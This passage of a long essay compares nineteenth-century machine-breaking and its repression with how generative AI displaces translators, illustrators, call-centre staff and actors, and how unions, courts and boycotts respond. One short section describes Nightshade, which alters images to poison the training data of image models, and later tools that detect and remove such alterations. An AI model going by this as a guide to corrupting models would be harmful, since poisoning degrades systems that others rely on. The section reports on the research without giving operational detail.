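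To separate the effects of punishment and concessions, researchers would need to compare places with similar riots but different punishments. They could start with the special commissions, which covered only five counties and transported a much larger share of defendants than other courts did. Kent and Norfolk had serious unrest but left their trials to the ordinary courts. Aidt and Franck's data record which counties had a special commission and what share of sentences was harsh. If repression encouraged farmers to use machines, adoption after 1830 should have recovered faster in Hampshire and Wiltshire than in equally riotous parts of Kent and Norfolk. The comparison would be imperfect because the government chose where to send the commissions, and the counties differed in their farms and wages.

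### The return of threshing by steam

When mechanical threshing revived in the south, it increasingly relied on steam. In 1841 Ransomes, an engineering firm from Ipswich, showed a portable steam engine for threshing at the Royal Agricultural Society's show in Liverpool. Horses pulled these engines from farm to farm, where a belt connected the engine to the threshing machine. Other firms followed, notably Clayton and Shuttleworth of Lincoln, and by the 1850s manufacturers were selling portable engines in large numbers. Later threshing machines also cleaned the grain and prepared it for market in the same operation.

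Most farmers hired this equipment from contractors, as some had hired horse-powered machines before 1830. Steam did the job faster and spared the farmer's horses. From the middle of the century, railways, towns and emigration also drew labourers away from the countryside, so farmers could rely less on plentiful, cheap labour in winter. In the terms used above, *g* had risen, and *p* had probably fallen too, because the riots were a decade or more in the past.

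By the last quarter of the century, the flail survived mainly on small farms. At most, then, the riots delayed the mechanisation of threshing in the south. We can't tell how long the delay was without knowing how many farmers would have used horse-powered machines in the 1830s had there been no attacks. Macdonald's evidence on costs suggests a modest number.

### Mechanisation after the Luddites

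The government had treated the Luddites even more severely. It sent 12,000 troops against them and made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and Horn counts more than thirty hangings in 1812–13. Textile manufacturers went on mechanising, but the attacks had also reached only a small part of the industry, so this is weaker evidence that machine-breaking was futile than is often assumed. In the Midlands, the Luddites of 1811–12 broke about 1,000 of the 25,000 stocking frames, or 4 per cent, and the frames were not a new technology.

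Elsewhere in the textile industry, machine-breakers did delay mechanisation. After an attack on machinery in Leicester in 1787, manufacturers there seem to have avoided mechanised spinning for a generation. In Wiltshire, skilled cloth finishers campaigned until 1802 against shearing frames and gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth. Petitioners recalled in 1816 that Trowbridge had had neither machine during the war, but said it was now getting more of them every day.

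Machinery advanced in the north, where courts hanged Luddites, but stayed out of Wiltshire, where Hobsbawm notes that the authorities never found the people really responsible for the violence of 1802. Punishment was not the only difference between the two regions. Wiltshire's finishers also kept much of their control over who could work in the trade, and the West Country was losing business to Yorkshire. Manufacturers in an expanding district had more reason to take risks than those in a declining one, whether or not machine-breakers were hanged.

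### Fear of the crowd in France

Horn makes the strongest case that repression mattered. He compares England with France, where crowds destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies in and around Rouen between July and October 1789. Rouen was at the centre of French attempts to copy English textile machinery. In Horn's account, French owners feared that the next attack would be part of a revolution, and many stopped investing, whereas English owners could count on the state to protect them.

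His best evidence comes from Troyes, in Champagne. On 9 September 1789 a crowd there murdered the mayor, Claude Huez. The crowd was angry about food, but placards had also accused Huez of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although this would put at least 800 people out of work. Several firms dropped plans to buy English-style machines, and a group of manufacturers later told the National Assembly that crowds often attacked such machinery during riots. Substantial investment did not resume until Napoleon took power a decade later.

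In September 1789 a crowd at Saint-Étienne burned the workshop where Jacques Sauvade made forks and other metal goods with a water-powered rolling mill. He had invested 5,000 livres and after two years received 1,500 in compensation. He then patented a ribbon-making machine, but decided the local workers would never let him use it, and moved his fork business to a quieter town in the Vosges. James Hargreaves, the English inventor of the spinning jenny, also moved after crowds wrecked his machines in the 1760s, but he chose Nottinghamshire, an area known for machine-breaking. Horn takes this as a sign of how much safer English owners felt.

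Two earlier historians of French industry, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, did not think that workers' hostility was a serious obstacle to mechanisation. There is some support for their view, since the authorities severely repressed the smaller attacks of 1790 and 1791 and compensated the owners. In Troyes, fear did stop some investment, but its effect on French industry as a whole is much harder to judge, because French firms had also faced stiff English competition since a trade treaty in 1786, and war and shortages of raw materials followed the Revolution.

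French authorities also punished rioters. After the riots in Rouen, they hanged six people and placed cannon on the routes into the city. Horn argues that French owners still lacked confidence that the government would be in control the following year. Between 1816 and 1821, under a more secure government, workers in a few southern French towns broke two new shearing machines. No court convicted anyone, and manufacturers went on installing the machines. Mechanisation could therefore continue without severe sentences, at least where the attacks were this small.

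English farmers in the 1830s had reason to be confident that the government would stay in control, having just seen it transport hundreds of people. This was apparently not enough to bring back the threshing machine, since the southern counties had to wait for steam. The sentences may have kept some farmers from abandoning their machines, and no existing comparison rules this out. But harsh repression probably affected the use of threshing machines less than the price of labour did. Repression could make a machine safer to own, but many farmers still had no good reason to want one where men would thresh all winter for very little.

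## What AI takes over in clerical and creative work

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request, is taking over single tasks in offices and studios, as the threshing machine did on farms. How much income a worker loses depends on what share of it came from the task, and on whether customers buy more when the work gets cheaper. By late 2026, some freelancers had lost a good deal of income, and US firms were hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI. There was little sign of a general fall in employment.

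### Losing a task without losing a job

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that firms can give to people or machines. In their model, a technology that takes over a task has a displacement effect, because firms need fewer people for that task. It also has a productivity effect, because the product becomes cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and firms then need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. Technology can also create new tasks for people. Employment falls if the displacement effect is larger than the other two effects combined.

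The threshing machine had a large displacement effect and created little new work for the men it displaced.

Office software has produced more new work so far. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote. Where employers promoted them, about 17 per cent had. Most users (85 per cent) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. A salaried clerk can do this because the employer has other work to hand over, but a freelancer who sells only one service has to find another buyer.

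### Why demand matters

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose that labour is the only cost of a task, that wages stay the same, and that AI multiplies each worker's output by *a*. If competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to 1/*a* of what it was and customers buy *a*^*e* times as much. Each unit now takes only 1/*a* of the labour, so the labour used in the task changes by a factor of

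*a*^*e* × 1/*a* = *a*^(*e* − 1)

If translators work twice as fast with AI, *a* = 2. If *e* = 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as many translations, and the labour needed is multiplied by 2^(−0.5), a fall of 29 per cent. If *e* = 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as many, and the labour needed rises by 41 per cent. For threshing, *e* was close to zero because the harvest was fixed, so the labour needed fell to about 1/*a* of its former amount, the fraction used earlier for the labourer's winter.

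The rise depends on sellers passing on the saving. If a translation agency kept part of it and the price fell only to 0.71 of its old level, customers with *e* = 1.5 would buy 1.68 times as much, and the labour needed would fall by 16 per cent. The formula also assumes that a person still does the task using the tool. If the software works alone, extra sales create no work for people in that task.

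When AI shortens a task, freelancers are more likely than employees to be paid less for it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, finds that most used generative AI and that most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Their clients could use the same tools, and prices came to be based on the shorter working time.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

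The largest payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used United States records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the group with the most such tasks.

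Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs about 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Most of those affected therefore failed to get work in the first place, whereas the threshers lost work they had been doing.

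The pattern of AI use also suggests that AI is a cause. The declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Employment did not fall in the same way for young workers in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help with a task. Base pay trends hardly differed between exposed and other jobs, although the records leave out bonuses, commissions and overtime.

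Other parts of the study weaken the case. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt young graduates, or that AI is best at what people learn in formal education. Exposed jobs have lost 30 points relative to other jobs since 2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed a boom during the pandemic. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

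Household survey data give a milder picture. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows the US Current Population Survey up to September 2026 and also finds that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind. But their employment was roughly flat in the latest period, while employment among people aged 30 to 49 in the same jobs had grown by 5 to 9 per cent. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with figures for early 2026, finds that the number of workers under 30 actually fell, by about 9 per cent in the quarter of occupations where exposure to AI had grown most, and by about 15 per cent among those without a degree.

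Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is the best evidence that AI is not the cause. They linked their survey to official records of pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations, and compared changes among chatbot users with changes among similar people who did not use chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent in either direction. Young people's employment in exposed jobs had declined in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not.

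This makes it hard to blame AI for the whole of the American gap, at least up to 2024, but the Danish records stop in December 2024, and the tools and their use have advanced a great deal since. A comparison between firms would also miss an effect that reached all of them, such as managers putting off hiring because they expected AI to improve. The pay records cover employees, so they leave out most freelancers who sell translations or drawings.

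### Customer service and office administration

Answering customers' questions is close to a single task. In a study published in 2025, support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced agents gained most. If the number of problems stayed the same, a firm could manage with about 13 per cent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87).

*Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an online essay, argues that demand for call centre work is fixed because there is a "lump of calls to answer". A human agent costs $2 to $10 a call, and the essay expects AI to answer calls for pennies. It says that some companies dismissed call centre staff and soon rehired them, and attributes this delay in replacing workers to weak technology. The economist Emma Harrington, interviewed by Fortune (2026), says software that reduces language barriers could instead increase demand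 for agents abroad by making it easier to trade labour between countries.

Global call centre employment has started to fall. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, put the number of workers 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's quarterly figures, which go back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent quarters. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in how companies handle their customers.

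In the Philippines, one of the industry's largest hubs, contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and reached 1.68 million. The economist JC Punongbayan discusses this growth of nearly 4 per cent in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Employment could still be falling worldwide, because companies may have moved work to the Philippines from richer countries while cutting the total. The figures also come from the industry, cover more than call centres and end in 2025. Punongbayan also warns that hiring might have been stronger without AI.

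Call centre workers who change jobs seldom move to better ones. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs examined, 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

Office administration is a looser bundle of tasks, and the evidence of loss is weaker. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours among Danish office clerks or in any of the other ten occupations they studied. Chatbot users even tended to move into clerical work, among other fields. American payroll records, however, show that young people's employment has grown more slowly in highly exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, a group that includes bank tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks, than in less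 exposed jobs. In occupations with few graduates, the gap affected workers up to the age of 30, so a few years of experience seem to protect a clerk less than they protect a software developer.

### Translation

Many freelance translators earn their living from one task, and online marketplaces record each job and its pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that used the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Translators completed fewer jobs afterwards, and their average earnings fell. Another study in the review found that translators' earnings fell without much change in their prices, so they lost income mainly because they had less work, as the threshers at Burnham in Buckinghamshire did.

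*From Producing to Validating* (2026), which deals with the loss of skills among freelancers, cites research in which freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost both contracts and earnings, and top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest. The losses were greatest for short jobs, according to a study by Teutloff and colleagues summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). But clients can switch to AI most easily on online marketplaces, so findings from them probably overstate the losses of translators with long-standing customers.

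The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports on a survey of 114 Belgian translators. Just over a third took in less money in 2024 than in 2023, just under a third took in more, and the rest saw no change. Eighty-five per cent used AI themselves.

China shows a similar contrast, with the value of the translation industry's output falling in 2025 while the number of people working in translation was growing by 0.9 per cent a year. These figures come from a national industry report cited at a Beijing book fair and covered by 樊 (2026) in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*. The fall in output is partly due to the statistics leaving out technology companies that sell AI translation. Machines alone handled nearly 30 per cent of the translation jobs that companies delivered, and people corrected a machine's draft in about 40 per cent.

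Translators call correcting a machine's translation post-editing. It can take away the most skilled part of the job even when the translator stays employed. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes clients who treat the machine's version as nearly finished and want the translator only to "fix" it. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that pay in an occupation can rise, even as employment falls, if technology takes over the tasks that need little expertise, but can fall if it takes over the expert tasks, because more people can do the work that is left.

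Interviews suggest that pay for general translation in China has fallen. In *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 republished from the WeChat account 新浪蜂鸟, four translators describe a shrinking market. Written work that once paid 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters now commonly pays 150 to 200. The older figure was for high-end work, so the fall for comparable jobs is probably smaller, and the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies had also reduced demand. One of the four, Anna, owns a translation company that now concentrates on medicine, and she can charge 8,000 yuan for a day of interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017. Newcomers cannot make the same move, because clients want experience and the low-paid jobs that used to provide it have become scarcer and pay even less.

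Interpreters who keep their jobs may still find them getting worse. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026), employees of LanguageLine Solutions, an American interpreting company, describe heavier workloads and erratic schedules.

### Illustration, copywriting and voice work

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, 46 per cent of 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32 per cent the year before. According to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, more than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and 22 per cent had seen their income fall by more than half. Clients had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, work similar to post-editing in translation, and 31 per cent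 had come under pressure to accept lower fees. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss, four in ten put it at £5,000 or more.

The Association of Illustrators asked for replies through an open call for evidence about AI, which was more likely to attract people whom AI had hurt. The 46 per cent figure is therefore a doubtful estimate for the whole profession, and a change in who replied could explain part of the increase since 2025. In its report, the association also blames a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

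Losing work to AI does not always mean earning less. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) covers a survey of 600 members of another British professional body. Over the year, more than half lost work to AI, yet respondents' income rose by 10 per cent.

Job advertisements and records of uploads are more reliable evidence than people's recollections. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* also summarises research by Demirci and colleagues, who compared advertisements for freelance work that AI could easily do with advertisements for more manual work. Postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compared artists who drew different characters and fictional worlds on Pixiv, a Japanese website for sharing illustrations. Artists whose subjects attracted the most AI images cut their uploads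 the most, and those with greater exposure to AI spread their work over a wider range of subjects. This is good evidence of competition from AI, but uploads don't measure paid commissions, since many people post drawings for pleasure.

The same research by Demirci and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect on copywriters, who write advertising and marketing text. Postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to those for manual jobs, but this figure combines copywriting with programming. *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did* (Chan, 2025) describes accounts that the journalist Brian Merchant collected from copywriters. They report that regular clients left, agencies closed and rates collapsed after late 2022. These accounts show how copywriters lose work, but not how common this is.

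The evidence is weakest for voice work. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* covers a joint report on lost creative work that Equity, the British performers' union, helped publish. No study seems to have tracked voice actors' bookings or income before and after cheap synthetic speech became available, as researchers have done for freelance translators.

### Forecasts and employers' explanations

Some of the most widely repeated figures about AI and jobs are predictions. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Nothing in the payroll data up to June 2026 resembles Amodei's forecast, but most of the five-year period he gave is still to come.

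Companies' plans are forecasts too. Revelio Labs notes that the call centre operator TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. Neither figure is a count of jobs lost, and the TaskUs chief executive has an interest in his claim because his company sells such services.

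When employers say that AI allowed them to cut staff, the cuts are real, but the employers may be wrong or selective about the cause. Investors are likely to prefer hearing about efficiency to hearing about falling sales. Layoff announcements can also leave out job losses. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, but the bank had no layoffs to report because those people worked for the contractor.

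### Which occupations resemble threshing

An occupation resembles threshing if one task supplies much of the income and the work disappears quickly. The earlier formula for a labourer's loss can allow for demand. With *s* again as the share of income that comes from the task, and on the same assumptions, each worker loses

*s*(1 − *a*^(*e* − 1))

With *a* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, a translator who earns 90 per cent of her income from translating would lose about 26 per cent of it. An administrator who spends a fifth of his paid time on a task that AI speeds up by the same factor would lose about 6 per cent, and his employer would probably give him something else to do. Both shares (*s*) are invented. Nobody has measured *s* across the six kinds of work, so the second column of the table is a judgement based on what the jobs involve.

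| Work | One task supplies most of the income? | Evidence of loss | Resemblance to threshing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance translation | Usually | Fewer jobs and lower earnings online; about as many Belgian translators gained as lost in 2024 | Closest, for general written work |
| Freelance illustration | Often | Postings for image work down 17%; 22% of surveyed illustrators lost over half their income, from all causes | Close, but on weaker evidence |
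| Copywriting | Often | Postings for writing and coding down 21%; personal accounts | Plausible |
| Customer service | Yes | Global call centre headcount 5.3% below its peak | Partial, because the loss is slow |
| Voice work | Often | No good measurement | Unknown |
| Office administration | Rarely | No significant effect in Denmark by the end of 2024; fewer young workers in exposed US jobs | Weak |

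Freelance translators of ordinary documents are the best match. They sell one service, machines now do much of it, and they bear the loss directly because they have no employer. Specialists such as Anna are in a different position, so the profession as a whole looks much better off than its worst-hit members.

Illustrators who live on small commissions may be just as badly placed. To confirm this, researchers would need illustrators' tax or bank records from before and after 2022 that separate illustration income from teaching and other work. The surveys are the closest evidence available, but they cover only people who chose to reply and cannot show how much of the fall in income AI caused.

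Like threshers, and unlike freelancers, call centre workers do the same task in large numbers for the same employer in the same place. If AI agents cut the cost of support by close to the 50 per cent that TaskUs's chief executive has suggested, and the number of calls did not grow, these workers' losses could become as fast and concentrated as the threshers'. So far, their losses have taken almost three years to reach 5 per cent.

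## How clerical and creative workers resist AI

Most peaceful resistance to AI aims to change the terms on which employers use it, the supply of training material, the demand for its output, or its use inside the workplace. Hollywood's unions have won the most detailed limits. Freelance illustrators and translators, whose position is closest to the threshers', rarely have an employer to bargain with, so they have turned to courts, protective software and their customers.

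The test of target and motive used for the machine-breakers can also be applied to protests by clerical and creative workers. These protests usually meet the test on target, since the AI tools do work that the protesters are paid to do. They meet it less often on motive, because many of the protesters would accept AI if they were asked for consent, paid for its use of their work, or given secure jobs.

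### Film and television writers

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, struck for 148 days in 2023 over pay, staffing, streaming and AI. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the contract they won, under which AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the work for which writers receive pay and credit.

This prevents a studio from generating a screenplay and paying a writer only the lower rewrite fee to revise it. The studio must instead treat that person as the screenplay's first writer. It must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives to writers, and it cannot require them to use AI. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

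The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, kept these terms and added little. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, but it cannot veto the licence. A key focus of the talks was the writers' health fund, which gained at least $321 million.

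The writers' target passes the test because a program that drafts screenplays does their job. Their motive passes only in part, because they wanted to stop AI from lowering their pay and taking their credit but still left themselves free to use it.

### Actors, replicas and synthetic performers

Actors face AI performances by digital replicas, which copy a real person's voice or appearance, and by synthetic performers, which are invented characters that resemble nobody in particular. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, and 78 per cent of those who voted approved the resulting contract.

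The SAG-AFTRA union's guide for members, *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), says that a producer must ask for an actor's consent at least 48 hours before scanning them, or when hiring them if that is later. The request must be conspicuous and include a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The producer owns the replica but needs new consent to use it in another project, and usually has to pay the actor again.

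The 2026 contract closed several gaps in these rules. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| Use of AI | Rule from 2023 | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary footage, without a scan | Coverage not explicit | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
| Replica the producer did not create, such as one the actor owns | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | At least a day performer's rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
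| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replica used during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | Producer must also show "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages |

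SAG-AFTRA had hoped for a simpler limit on synthetic performers. Under its proposed "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, a producer would have paid into a fund what a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called the tax a nonstarter, because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

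A producer must show that a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" over both a human performance and a replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. The parties did not define that term. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and he regards the uncertainty itself as a deterrent.

A producer's reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for a farmer who feared an attack on his threshing machine. Suppose the producer would save $20,000 by using a synthetic performer but might have to pay $100,000 in damages. If the chance of losing in arbitration exceeds 20 per cent, the expected damages exceed the saving, even before counting the cost of a month's delay. These figures are invented, and no arbitrator's ruling yet shows how large the damages would be.

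Advertisers had already accepted something close to the Tilly tax. Guidance from the Joint Policy Committee (2025), which negotiates for advertisers, covers commercials that use a synthetic performer alongside at least one human in a main on-camera role. For the synthetic performer, the producer owes one and a half session fees, pension and health contributions, and any further fees that a human would have earned at union rates. An advertiser that replaces someone paid the union minimum therefore gains only if it saves more than half a session fee on other things, such as travel or studio time. It could still save a lot by replacing a star who charges far more.

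Of the actors' gains, this fee comes closest to targeted resistance because it makes the tool too expensive to be worth using to replace actors. The rules on replicas instead let the actor sell the use of the tool.

### The video game strike

Video game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025, mainly over AI. They ended the dispute with a 95 per cent vote for a new agreement, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*.

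Their contract sets a price for each use of a replica. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, explains that an employer who generates new dialogue from a performer's voice pays by the line, and that a line is about ten words. The performer must agree in a separate document or a specially signed rider, which must state whether the employer will use the voice to generate speech live during play. For most uses, an employer cannot obtain consent for future games when it first hires a performer. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must also report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay.

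These performers resisted a tool that could do exactly the work they sold, but they fought for control and payment and accepted its use on those terms. The rules did not cover ordinary animation software or noise reduction.

Voice actors in television animation gained further AI protections without a strike. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) reported the terms in early October, and union members approved the contracts by the end of the month.

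### Call centres and consumer law

Clerical workers have also fought over AI, usually in smaller disputes. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would replace 45 customer service staff. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The bank withdrew the cuts and told Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*).

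The union forced the bank to defend its demand forecast, which was wrong. The union's case would have been much weaker if the bot had worked well. The 45 workers also had a union and a tribunal on their side, unlike the offshore contractor's staff who lost their jobs after the same bank introduced AI.

In the United States, staff at the National Abortion Hotline struck for 24 hours after their employer refused protections against AI that they considered minimal. The Communications Workers of America reports that the staff won a three-year contract that stops management from introducing AI unilaterally. They worried about being replaced, but also about AI systems being used to monitor patients and collect their data, so only part of their motive passes the test.

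Other agreements protect jobs without mentioning AI. CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026) commits the telephone company to hiring 280 call centre workers in New York and New England. It also raises the share of technical support calls that Verizon's own staff must handle from 70 per cent to 73 per cent by 2028, with contractors taking the rest. This protects staff well against outsourcing but could do little to protect them against a chatbot. If software answered 20 of every 100 calls and the rule counted only the other 80, staff would handle 73 per cent of those, or about 58 calls, down from 70.

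Spain's Customer Service Act, passed in December 2025, goes further. It bans fully automated customer service at the businesses it covers and gives callers the right to ask for a person, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. The law firm Letslaw says companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, so nobody can yet say how many jobs the law will save. It may keep some agents employed, but parliament passed it to protect consumers, and it is not an act of resistance by workers.

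American senators proposed something similar in the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The bill would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and would deny federal grants and guaranteed loans to employers that move call centres abroad. The last action on its official record is its referral to a committee in July 2025.

### Keeping work out of the training data

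Writers, illustrators, voice actors and musicians complain that AI companies trained their models on creative work without permission or payment, and that the models now compete with them. Copyright gives them a claim against companies that never employed them. But copyright covers particular works, so it does not protect an occupation from competition.

In January 2023 three American artists sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, and other companies. A judge let their central copyright claims go ahead in August 2024. Writers who sued Anthropic reached a settlement sooner. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the company could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, under the American doctrine of fair use, but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000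 books.

That settlement is large, but it covers only the piracy. A company that buys one copy of each book can rely on the same ruling to train a model, and authors who lose commissions as a result receive no compensation.

Screenwriters have a further difficulty because studios usually own the copyright in their scripts. In December 2024 the Writers Guild therefore wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI companies from using writers' work. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney six months later, though nobody has shown that the letter prompted them. In November 2025 the guild backed the information company Thomson Reuters in a case against Ross Intelligence. A court had already rejected Ross's fair use defence.

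Some artists alter their pictures instead. Glaze, a program that Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023, makes small changes to an image's pixels that are meant to be barely noticeable to people but to make the image resemble a different style to an AI model. A model trained on a glazed charcoal portrait might learn to associate the artist's name with abstract painting.

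Nightshade, from the same group, is closer to sabotage. For example, it can alter a picture of a dog so that a model trained on it learns features of a cat. In the group's experiments, fewer than a hundred such pictures could spoil a model's output for one subject.

Later research gives artists little reason to rely on either Glaze or Nightshade. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig et al., 2024) found that simple steps, such as enlarging an image with ordinary software, removed much of the protection from Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 the developers of the program LightShed reported that it detected pictures altered by Nightshade more than 99 per cent of the time and could remove most of the alteration. Better protective software cannot easily help pictures already online, because their protection stays as it was and anyone who has downloaded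 them can wait for a better way to remove it.

Nightshade comes closer to machine-breaking than anything else described here, because it is meant to damage the model. But its makers present it as a way to make training without permission more expensive than paying for a licence. An artist who would accept a licence has the same motive as the framework knitters of 1811, who wanted fair terms from the hosiers. An artist who wants no image generator trained on anybody's work, because image generators take commissions away from artists, fully meets the test.

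### Boycotts, labels and "no AI" policies

In December 2022 artists covered ArtStation, a website where illustrators show their portfolios, with identical images protesting against AI. ArtStation responded by adding a tag that let artists mark their work as off limits for training, but it did not ban AI images. Other organizations have made refusing AI a selling point. The maker of Procreate, a popular drawing app, promised in 2024 never to add generative AI, and the Authors Guild began certifying books as "Human Authored" in 2025.

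Labels can work only if customers care who made the product. Bellaiche and colleagues, in *Humans versus AI* (2023), showed people AI-made pictures and randomly labelled some of them as human work. Participants preferred the ones labelled as human. This is encouraging for illustrators, but people can rate a picture highly without paying for it, and a client with a small budget may still choose the cheaper image.

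The boycott of Duolingo, a language-learning company, showed how weak this kind of protest can be. In April 2025 its chief executive announced that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Angry users said they were deleting the app. The next quarter, Duolingo still had about 40 per cent more daily users than a year earlier. The protest may have slowed the company's growth, but it did not make the policy unprofitable.

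The contractors' work fits the target, but most of the protesters were customers. The customers count as targeted resisters only if they were protesting on the contractors' behalf. Some just feared that the lessons would get worse.

### Refusing to use AI at work

Workers can also resist by refusing to use AI. Screenwriters now have a contractual right to refuse, and journalists have been the most successful at getting tools removed. At Politico, management introduced AI reporting tools without the agreement of the journalists' union. The union won in arbitration, and management dismantled the tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The tools produced reporting, which is a task journalists do, so the case fits the comparison with the Swing Riots. However, the journalists objected to inaccurate output and the broken agreement as well as the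 threat to their work.

Most refusal is probably quiet. An employee ignores a chatbot, skips the training or does a task the old way. This is hard to count and harder to interpret, because someone who isn't resisting displacement may still avoid a tool because it makes mistakes, company data is confidential or the old way is quicker.

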